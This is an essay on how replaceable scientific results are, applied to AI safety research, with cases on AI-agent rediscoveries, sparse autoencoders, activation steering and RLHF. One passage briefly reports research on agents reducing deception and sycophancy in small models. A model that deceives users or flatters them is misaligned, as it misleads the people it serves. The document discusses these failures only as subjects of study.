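In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search they ran with copies of Claude. The agents examined the DNA around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. One of the top candidates was a family of these enzymes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The search took 949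 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" (Hunt 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

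Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude identifying the family by examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. This is good evidence that the pattern was visible in the data, but weaker evidence about why the agents looked closely at this family, since a model's training can affect what it treats as interesting.

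Researchers could check this by repeating the search with a model trained before the Copenhagen team first shared its findings. If that model also picked out the repeats, the shared information was not needed. A failure would be harder to interpret, because older models are also usually less capable.

Other biologists may have been close too. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", according to Bot Mutiny. If so, the observation was easy to replace whether or not Anthropic's search was independent. The system's function may be much harder to find, and Anthropic does not yet know it. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports one biologist's complaint that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. By that standard, nobody had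 yet shown that the agents could replace the biologists' main contribution.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Cryptographers measure this difficulty with a set of challenge numbers. Eric Lu factored one of them, the 862-bit RSA-260, on 3 September 2026 (date from Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Stephen Weis factored another, of 896 bits, on 19 September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Lu, who works at Cognition, used its coding agent Devin, and that Weis, who works at Anthropic, used Claude.

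Earlier records had usually lasted much longer. *Integer Factoring Records* lists records from May 2005, December 2009, December 2019 and February 2020. The last two came less than three months apart, but the same six people set both. The two records in 2026 came from different people at different companies, after six and a half years without a new record.

The two numbers are different, so anyone who needed the factors of RSA-260 could not have used Weis's result. But if the result is counted as a new factoring record, losing Lu would have delayed it by at most 16 days, provided Weis still finished on the same date. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers, factoring Weis's number took about 2.6 times as much computation as Lu's and nearly seven times as much as the 2020 record. That record took the equivalent of roughly 2,700 years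 on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*).

Both men's agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. Neither man needed a new mathematical idea. Other people could presumably have done this work earlier, but it may have been too laborious to be worth their time. Agents seem to have removed that obstacle for several people at once.

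### Waits of weeks and doubtful independence

For problems like these, it makes more sense to measure the wait for someone else to find the result in weeks than in years. If others have a 10% chance of finding it each week, the average wait is ten weeks, and the chance that they still haven't found it after a year is only 0.4%. A wait this short is most plausible when the question is precise and a computer can check the answer. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof about fluids, and anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the two primes, but no comparable program can confirm what an unfamiliar enzyme does.

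These three cases cannot show how often agents duplicate one another's results, since they drew attention partly because of the overlaps. Merton's list of multiples had the same bias. In his November post, Tao also reports that Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, and he names no rival for that result.

A quick rediscovery may also be hard to use. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is enormous and exists only in Lean, so mathematicians still have to work out its strategy. Even the November Navier–Stokes paper needs more work before it is a properly written proof.

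A rumour that someone else has solved a problem may now prompt rivals to start work on it. When a project took years, such a rumour was a good reason to stop, but OpenAI's researchers started after hearing one. The rumour is useful evidence that a solution exists, and a company with spare computing power can try for a few days to find it. Agents may therefore produce more multiples, but fewer of them may be truly independent.

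Similar models may also produce the same ideas, because companies train them on much of the same material. The evidence from these cases is mixed. Both factoring projects adapted existing software, but OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from those of Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If models tend to take the same approaches, thousands of copies may all miss the same results, as human teams that share a method may.

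Historians can often use letters, drafts and publications to judge whether two discoverers worked independently. When a scientist discusses unpublished work with a rival's AI product, the relevant records include the company's logs and training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Mestre has said he will stop using Claude. If many scientists do the same, it will be easier to establish independence, but they will lose the AI's help.

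### Carrying out safety research and choosing it

AI agents can already do some AI safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

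This is good evidence that agents can replace people in finding a method once someone has defined the failure and a way to measure it. An agent can try one method, look at the score and try another. The result may not carry over to larger models, or to failures that researchers don't yet know how to measure.

Agents seem much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a third scored below 50%.

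With 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 correct answers, and someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Since this was the best score among several models, it is weak evidence that any of them had useful judgement. The lower scores in November could also be due to chance, so they do not show that models are getting worse. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed.

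For now, agents probably raise h most for safety results that somebody has already specified, and much less for results that depend on recognizing that a new question matters. This could change quickly. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem eight days after the company says it began training the new model, so tests of models a few months old may be a poor guide to the next ones.

Agents might also reduce the need for good judgement about which proposals to test, before they acquire that judgement themselves. If a group has 100 proposals and agents can test each for $1,000, it can test them all for $100,000 and keep whatever works. If each test cost $1 million, the group would still have to choose which to run. Cheap tests would not help with proposals whose success nobody can measure, or with questions nobody has thought to propose.

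## What the base rates imply for AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them from causing serious harm. Nobody has measured how often their results would have appeared without them, but the field has some well-documented cases, including methods that several teams published within months of each other and theories that apparently only one person was close to finding.

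### Two papers on sparse autoencoders

In autumn 2023 two teams published nearly the same method for working out what a language model represents internally. When a model processes text, each of its artificial neurons produces a number, called its activation. Researchers would like each neuron to respond to one recognisable thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by using a pattern across many neurons for each feature.

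A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover those patterns. It rewrites the list of activations, x, as a sum of a few patterns taken from a long list:

x ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + ...

Here each f is a pattern and each c is how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − Σ cₖfₖ‖² + α Σ |cₖ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using patterns, which pushes most of the c's to zero, and α sets how heavy the penalty is.

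In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried this on two small models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. By an automated score, the patterns were easier to interpret than individual neurons, though the advantage was minimal in the final layer. One pattern responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write an "s" next. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported a more detailed study from Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained on 8 billion examples and split the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 patterns, most of which they could interpret.

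Both teams had earlier work to build on. In September 2022 Anthropic researchers published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which suggested this general approach as one of three ways to deal with the problem. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge responded with an interim report on sparse autoencoders. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) dates that report to 2022. Sharkey then joined Cunningham's team, and Bricken and colleagues describe their method as similar to the one in the report.

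So the last step was a multiple discovery, and losing either team in 2023 would probably have delayed the basic method by only weeks. Without *Toy Models*, both papers might have been delayed much longer. That is uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2021 study that had already applied a similar technique to a language model.

The papers were not perfect substitutes either. Cunningham's team mostly studied the running total that a model passes from layer to layer, while Anthropic's team studied the neurons inside a layer. Anthropic's much larger demonstration may have done more to persuade people that the method was worth using. Later researchers have drawn on both papers, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites them together.

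### Steering a model from the inside

Several groups also found ways to change a language model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a very simple method. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded its activations at one layer, h₊ and h₋. When the model later processed a different prompt, with activations h, they replaced h at that layer with

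h + c(h₊ − h₋),

where c sets the strength of the push. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of one model's responses mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% normally.

Turner's team published its paper in August 2023. In June, another group had published *Inference-Time Intervention*, which used a similar method to make a model answer more truthfully. That group trained simple classifiers to find the parts of the model that responded differently to true and false statements, then shifted the activations of only those parts. Its method needed as few as 40 examples, whereas Turner's team needed only two prompts.

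Turner and colleagues write that the other group worked independently. But *Inference-Time Intervention* cites a 2023 work by Turner as earlier research on steering, so that group had evidently read some version of Turner's work before finishing the paper. They may still have had the idea before reading it. Two more groups published related methods later in 2023, and Turner's team says only that these followed its own work.

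The number of discoverers depends on what we count as the discovery. Image researchers were adding a "smile" direction to pictures of faces by 2016, and in 2022 another team had steered language models with vectors found by a slower process of trial and correction. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes several other ways to obtain such vectors, including comparing harmful with harmless text and training on people's preferences. If any one of these groups had been lost, others would still have found the general idea of steering. The two-prompt version might have taken a little longer, though the step from the other methods seems small.

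### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training rewards the system for outputs the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017, later assessed what that work had changed.

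Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that others would definitely have developed RLHF sooner or later, because companies would have needed it once language models became commercially important. He thought the early work was valuable anyway, because it gave researchers a basic method whose failures they could study and let them start sooner on harder problems, such as how to judge an AI system's work when people can't easily check it.

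In the comments on the post, a critic doubted that RLHF was so replaceable, arguing that it was responsible for most of the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The critic added that the only other company to have built its own version by then was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that OpenAI could have made a very similar product by training on good example conversations, and that the ChatGPT team would have found RLHF or something equally good.

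Neither of them could name a second group that had developed the method independently. RLHF is therefore at best a forestalled multiple, and the evidence for that is one discoverer's opinion. Christiano knew the field extremely well, but he was also answering the charge that his work had sped up dangerous AI. That charge is weaker if someone else would have done the work, though he would then also deserve less credit for its benefits. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

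His account is better evidence that colleagues could replace one another within the project. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to apply the method to language models. Christiano took over when Irving left, and Jan Leike took over when Christiano left in 2021. The work continued each time, but all three men had access to the same code, computers and colleagues, so we can't tell how long an outside group would have needed.

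### Proposed singletons

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, published logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where no trader whose strategy a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

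Some people who know this area think that nobody else was close to finding the result. One recalled assuming, on first hearing of it, that it could not be true in any interesting sense, because well-known paradoxes of self-reference seemed to rule it out. That is fairly good evidence that this person was not about to find it, but weaker evidence about Garrabrant's colleagues, several of whom had worked on the same problem. Very few people anywhere were looking for such a theory, so the lack of a rival may be better evidence of how few people were trying than of how hard the problem was.

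Singular learning theory is another candidate, and it came from outside AI safety. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it to describe models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its central quantity, λ, describes how quickly the volume of settings with error below ε shrinks as ε decreases. When ε is small, that volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

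For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its error is a² + b². The settings with an error below ε fill a circle with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If the error is only a², b can take any value in its range. The settings then fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ and good settings are much more common. Some safety researchers hope to use λ to detect when a network's internal structure changes during training.

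Whether Watanabe was irreplaceable again depends on how broadly his contribution is described. Many researchers had noticed that networks seem to work better when a wide range of settings gives a low error, but hardly anyone else seems to have been developing his mathematics. Losing a safety researcher could not have prevented the theory from being developed, though it might have delayed its use in AI safety. For results imported from elsewhere, the number of people who read outside the field matters more than the number who work in it.

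### Why these cases can't give a rate

These five cases are hand-picked. They are well known, and first-hand accounts of them are easy to find, so they have the same selection bias as Merton's list of multiples. They show that both quick duplication and long leads are possible in AI safety, but not how common either is.

We should expect a few striking duplicates even if most results are hard to replace. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links to recent work by topic. If 800 results each had a 2.5% chance that another team would produce the same thing within a year, there would be about 20 duplicates. Writing about only the five most striking would make it look as though teams in the field were often racing to the same results.

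A usable estimate would need a random sample. Researchers could draw 100 results from a list like this, ask specialists to look for close matches from the year before and after, and then ask the researchers involved what they had read and when. Asking other teams which projects they dropped after seeing the result would also help. The study could take just a few months, and if it were done while memories were fresh, it would reveal much more than historians can learn about the 1870s.

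### Choosing a reference class

Without such a study, we have to borrow h from fields that resemble AI safety. Clancy suggests 2 to 3% a year for ordinary papers and uses 10% as an illustration for important ones, while the data on protein structures suggest 4 to 9%. These figures have very different implications, and there are good arguments for both low and high values.

The field's small size suggests a low figure. In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. These estimates count staff at known safety organisations, so they miss many people at universities and in China. They listed 10 technical staff at one centre, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests a smaller field, in which everyone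 focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Even with 2,000 technical researchers, the field would be small compared with machine learning as a whole.

These people are also spread unevenly over many problems. The section on tests of AI systems in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 34 papers on measuring what models can do, 13 on how well they act on their own, and six on whether they have dangerous knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. Paper counts are only a rough guide to the number of teams, but some problems probably have dozens of teams and others one or none.

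Other features of the field suggest a high figure. Researchers often agree about which problems matter, and they post early results online, so everyone gets the information needed for the next step at the same time. Only about 13 months passed between *Toy Models of Superposition* and the second of the two papers on sparse autoencoders. The number of researchers is also growing quickly. Training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, though most are junior and many will not stay in the field. AI agents can already improve on researchers' ideas when someone has specified the problem and a way to score the answers.

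Fast publication also hides duplicates, as preprints do elsewhere in machine learning, so seeing few duplicates would not show that h is low.

No single figure fits all of AI safety, so the table gives rough judgements rather than measurements for three kinds of result. Someone who knows a particular problem well should prefer their own estimate.

| Kind of result | Nearest comparison | Rough h | Still missing after 5 years |
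|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious next step after a widely read paper, with an easy way to check success | Sparse autoencoders | 50% or more | 3% or less |
| A solution to a recognised problem that a few teams are working on | Protein structures, Clancy's important ideas | 4 to 10% | 59 to 82% |
| An answer to a question that hardly anyone is asking | Ordinary papers | 1 to 3% | 86 to 95% |

The third figure could easily be too high. Ordinary papers mostly answer questions that somebody else might have asked, but a really new question may have an h close to zero until the field changes. Agents may soon make the figures for the first two kinds too low.

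### A result with a deadline

Suppose a company will deploy a powerful new kind of AI in five years, and a certain test would show whether it is safe. Each team working on the test has a 2% chance of finding it in any year, independently of the others. If one team would have found it but never starts, the chance that n other teams all fail for five years is

0.98^(5n).

The result is still missing at the deadline 5% of the time with 30 other teams and 82% of the time with two.

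One more team has a 9.6% chance of finding the test within five years, but it changes the outcome only if all the others fail. It therefore raises the chance of having the test in time by 0.5 percentage points if 30 other teams are looking for it, and by 7.9 points if two are.

Now change one assumption, and let AI agents multiply every team's yearly chance by ten, to 20%.

| Other teams | Missing at 2% a year | Gain from one more team | Missing at 20% a year | Gain from one more team |
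|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 0.5 points | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1 points |
| 2 | 82% | 7.9 points | 11% | 7.2 points |
| None | 100% | 9.6 points | 100% | 67 points |

When two other teams are working on a problem, agents make it probable that the result arrives in time, where before it probably would not have. A new team still adds almost as much as it did without agents, because they help that team too. When nobody else is working on the problem, agents make the new team about seven times as useful. If no team takes up the problem, a tenfold speedup has no effect on it. Faster research therefore makes it more important to notice problems that nobody is working on.

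The calculation is very sensitive to the assumption that teams fail independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the available agents are no help with this problem, perhaps because they are all built on similar models with the same blind spot. The two other teams would then each have a 2% chance a year if the agents are no help and 20% if they are, and the test would be missing at the deadline 46% of the time rather than 11%. A shorter deadline also matters a good deal. With only two years, 30 teams that each have a 2% chance a year would leave the result missing 30% of the time.

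### Wentworth's advice

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, drew on the history of multiples in a 2024 post on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. He argued that a discoverer changed little if somebody else would have had the result soon afterwards, so people who want to make a large difference through their own research should take inspiration from discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Nobody seemed to have a list of these, so he asked readers for examples. One of his own was Claude Shannon's theory of information, whose nearest forerunner, he thought, was 20 years older and lacked its central ideas.

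The deadline example supports this advice, since one more team adds about 20 times as much to a problem with no other teams as to a problem with 30. But the example assumes that we can tell which problems have no other teams, that all the problems are equally worth solving, and that there is no value in being early or in doing the work twice. Readers' replies and the field's history cast doubt on all of these assumptions.

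It is hard to know that nobody else is close to the same discovery. One reader suggested, as a candidate for a singleton, a 2021 model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues that estimates how far apart expanding alien civilisations are likely to be. Another reader then produced his own rough draft on the same question from 2016. He had never finished it because he thought the result was too minor and nobody he talked to was interested. Hanson's paper was much more detailed, so the draft was not a full substitute. Still, the earlier work had left no public record, and it came to light only because he happened to read the discussion.

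The best evidence that a researcher was years ahead of others comes from results that others wanted but could not copy. For example, Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms in the seventeenth century, kept his lens-making methods secret, and other lens makers took many years to match his microscopes. Most AI safety researchers publish their methods, so the field has few such cases.

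Small gains in time can also add up. One reader imagined a field that makes one important discovery a year, each depending on the one before. Someone who makes next year's discovery this year brings every later discovery forward by a year, even if a rival would have made the same discovery only 12 months later. If each year's progress is worth $1 billion a year to the world, the gain is $1 billion in every following year. This holds only if nothing else delays the next discovery.

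Christiano defended RLHF with the same kind of argument. He thought having the method early let people start sooner on problems they could not study without it, though he did not think it was a singleton.

Parallel work also helps to show whether a result is right. One of Cunningham's co-authors later described the overlap with Anthropic's paper as a form of replication. The two teams had looked at different parts of different models, so, as with the Irvine and Leiden protein structures, they had not just done the same experiment twice. If safety researchers rely on a method to decide whether an AI system is dangerous, a second team that gets the same answer may be worth more than a new method nobody has checked.

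Finally, people may be avoiding a problem for good reason. Suppose 80% of problems with 30 teams are worth solving, compared with 20% of problems that nobody works on. The expected gain from joining the crowded problem falls from 0.5 to 0.4 points, and the gain from taking up the neglected one falls from 9.6 to 1.9. The neglected problem is still the better choice, but by a factor of five rather than 20. If only one neglected problem in 50 were worth solving, the crowded one would be better.

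The early history of RLHF includes good and bad reasons for avoiding a problem. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to wrongly thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. Christiano also hoped to have AI systems help people judge harder work, for instance by debating each other. He later said he had underestimated how large models would need to be for this to become interesting, by a factor of about 100. People who ignored this second problem until models were larger may have lost very little.

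So Wentworth's advice is useful for someone about to become the 31st team on a popular problem, but it doesn't justify choosing a problem only because it is unpopular. A sensible check is to ask several people who know the area why they aren't working on the problem. If they give the same convincing reason, it is probably neglected because it is hard or unimportant. If they have never thought about it, or each assumed someone else was working on it, the case for taking it up is much stronger.

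### When a safety researcher leaves

The studies of scientists who died suggest that if a leading safety researcher left, others might publish as many papers on the topic within a few years but ask different questions.

Evidence from scientists' deaths may not fully carry over to AI safety, because those scientists were mostly late in their careers and their fields had plenty of trained outsiders who could move in. AI safety researchers are usually much younger, and most who leave take another job, where they can still publish or answer questions. Christiano, for example, left OpenAI to work on theory. Such a departure should do less damage than a death, unless the new employer keeps the research secret.

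Advice may be harder to replace than papers. Safety organisations report many applications from junior researchers but a shortage of experienced people who can supervise them. This fits Oettl's finding that immunologists' work suffered most when they lost coauthors known for helpful criticism. Losing a researcher who supervises five projects could affect all five, even if someone else quickly publishes the paper that researcher was writing.

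A prominent agenda might also deter alternatives, as the star scientists' standing may have done. There is no direct evidence of this in AI safety. *Toy Models of Superposition* clearly attracted people, but it may have attracted them mostly to one approach. The paper also suggested building models without superposition in the first place. Bricken and colleagues report that they spent a lot of time on this and concluded that it would not work for language models, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things even without superposition. That is a good reason to drop the idea, but if outsiders dropped it only because Anthropic had, a mistake by one team could leave an approach untried for years without anyone noticing the missing result.

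### What does not follow from the base rates

A researcher's work can make a large difference even when h is high. If a dangerous system will arrive in one year and others would take two years to find a safety test for it, the test is fully replaceable in the long run, but the researcher's work still determines whether it exists before the system arrives.

A low average h also doesn't mean that a particular result is safe from rivals. A researcher who is testing the obvious extension of last month's most discussed paper should expect others to be testing it too.

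A low h doesn't show that a contribution is valuable either. Some results are never rediscovered because nobody needs them, and a method that nobody else would have found has no value if it would never have been used.

If a dangerous technique would otherwise have appeared three years later, publishing it now gives the world three fewer years to prepare. People sometimes justify risky research by saying that someone else would do it anyway, but that argument leaves out this lost time. It is equally incomplete when applied to useful research, whose benefits it would cancel. Anyone who uses replaceability to excuse a harm should apply the same h when claiming credit for a benefit.

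The base rates are also little help in deciding whether to accept a particular job, because they describe how replaceable results are, and the next-best applicant may work on something else entirely.
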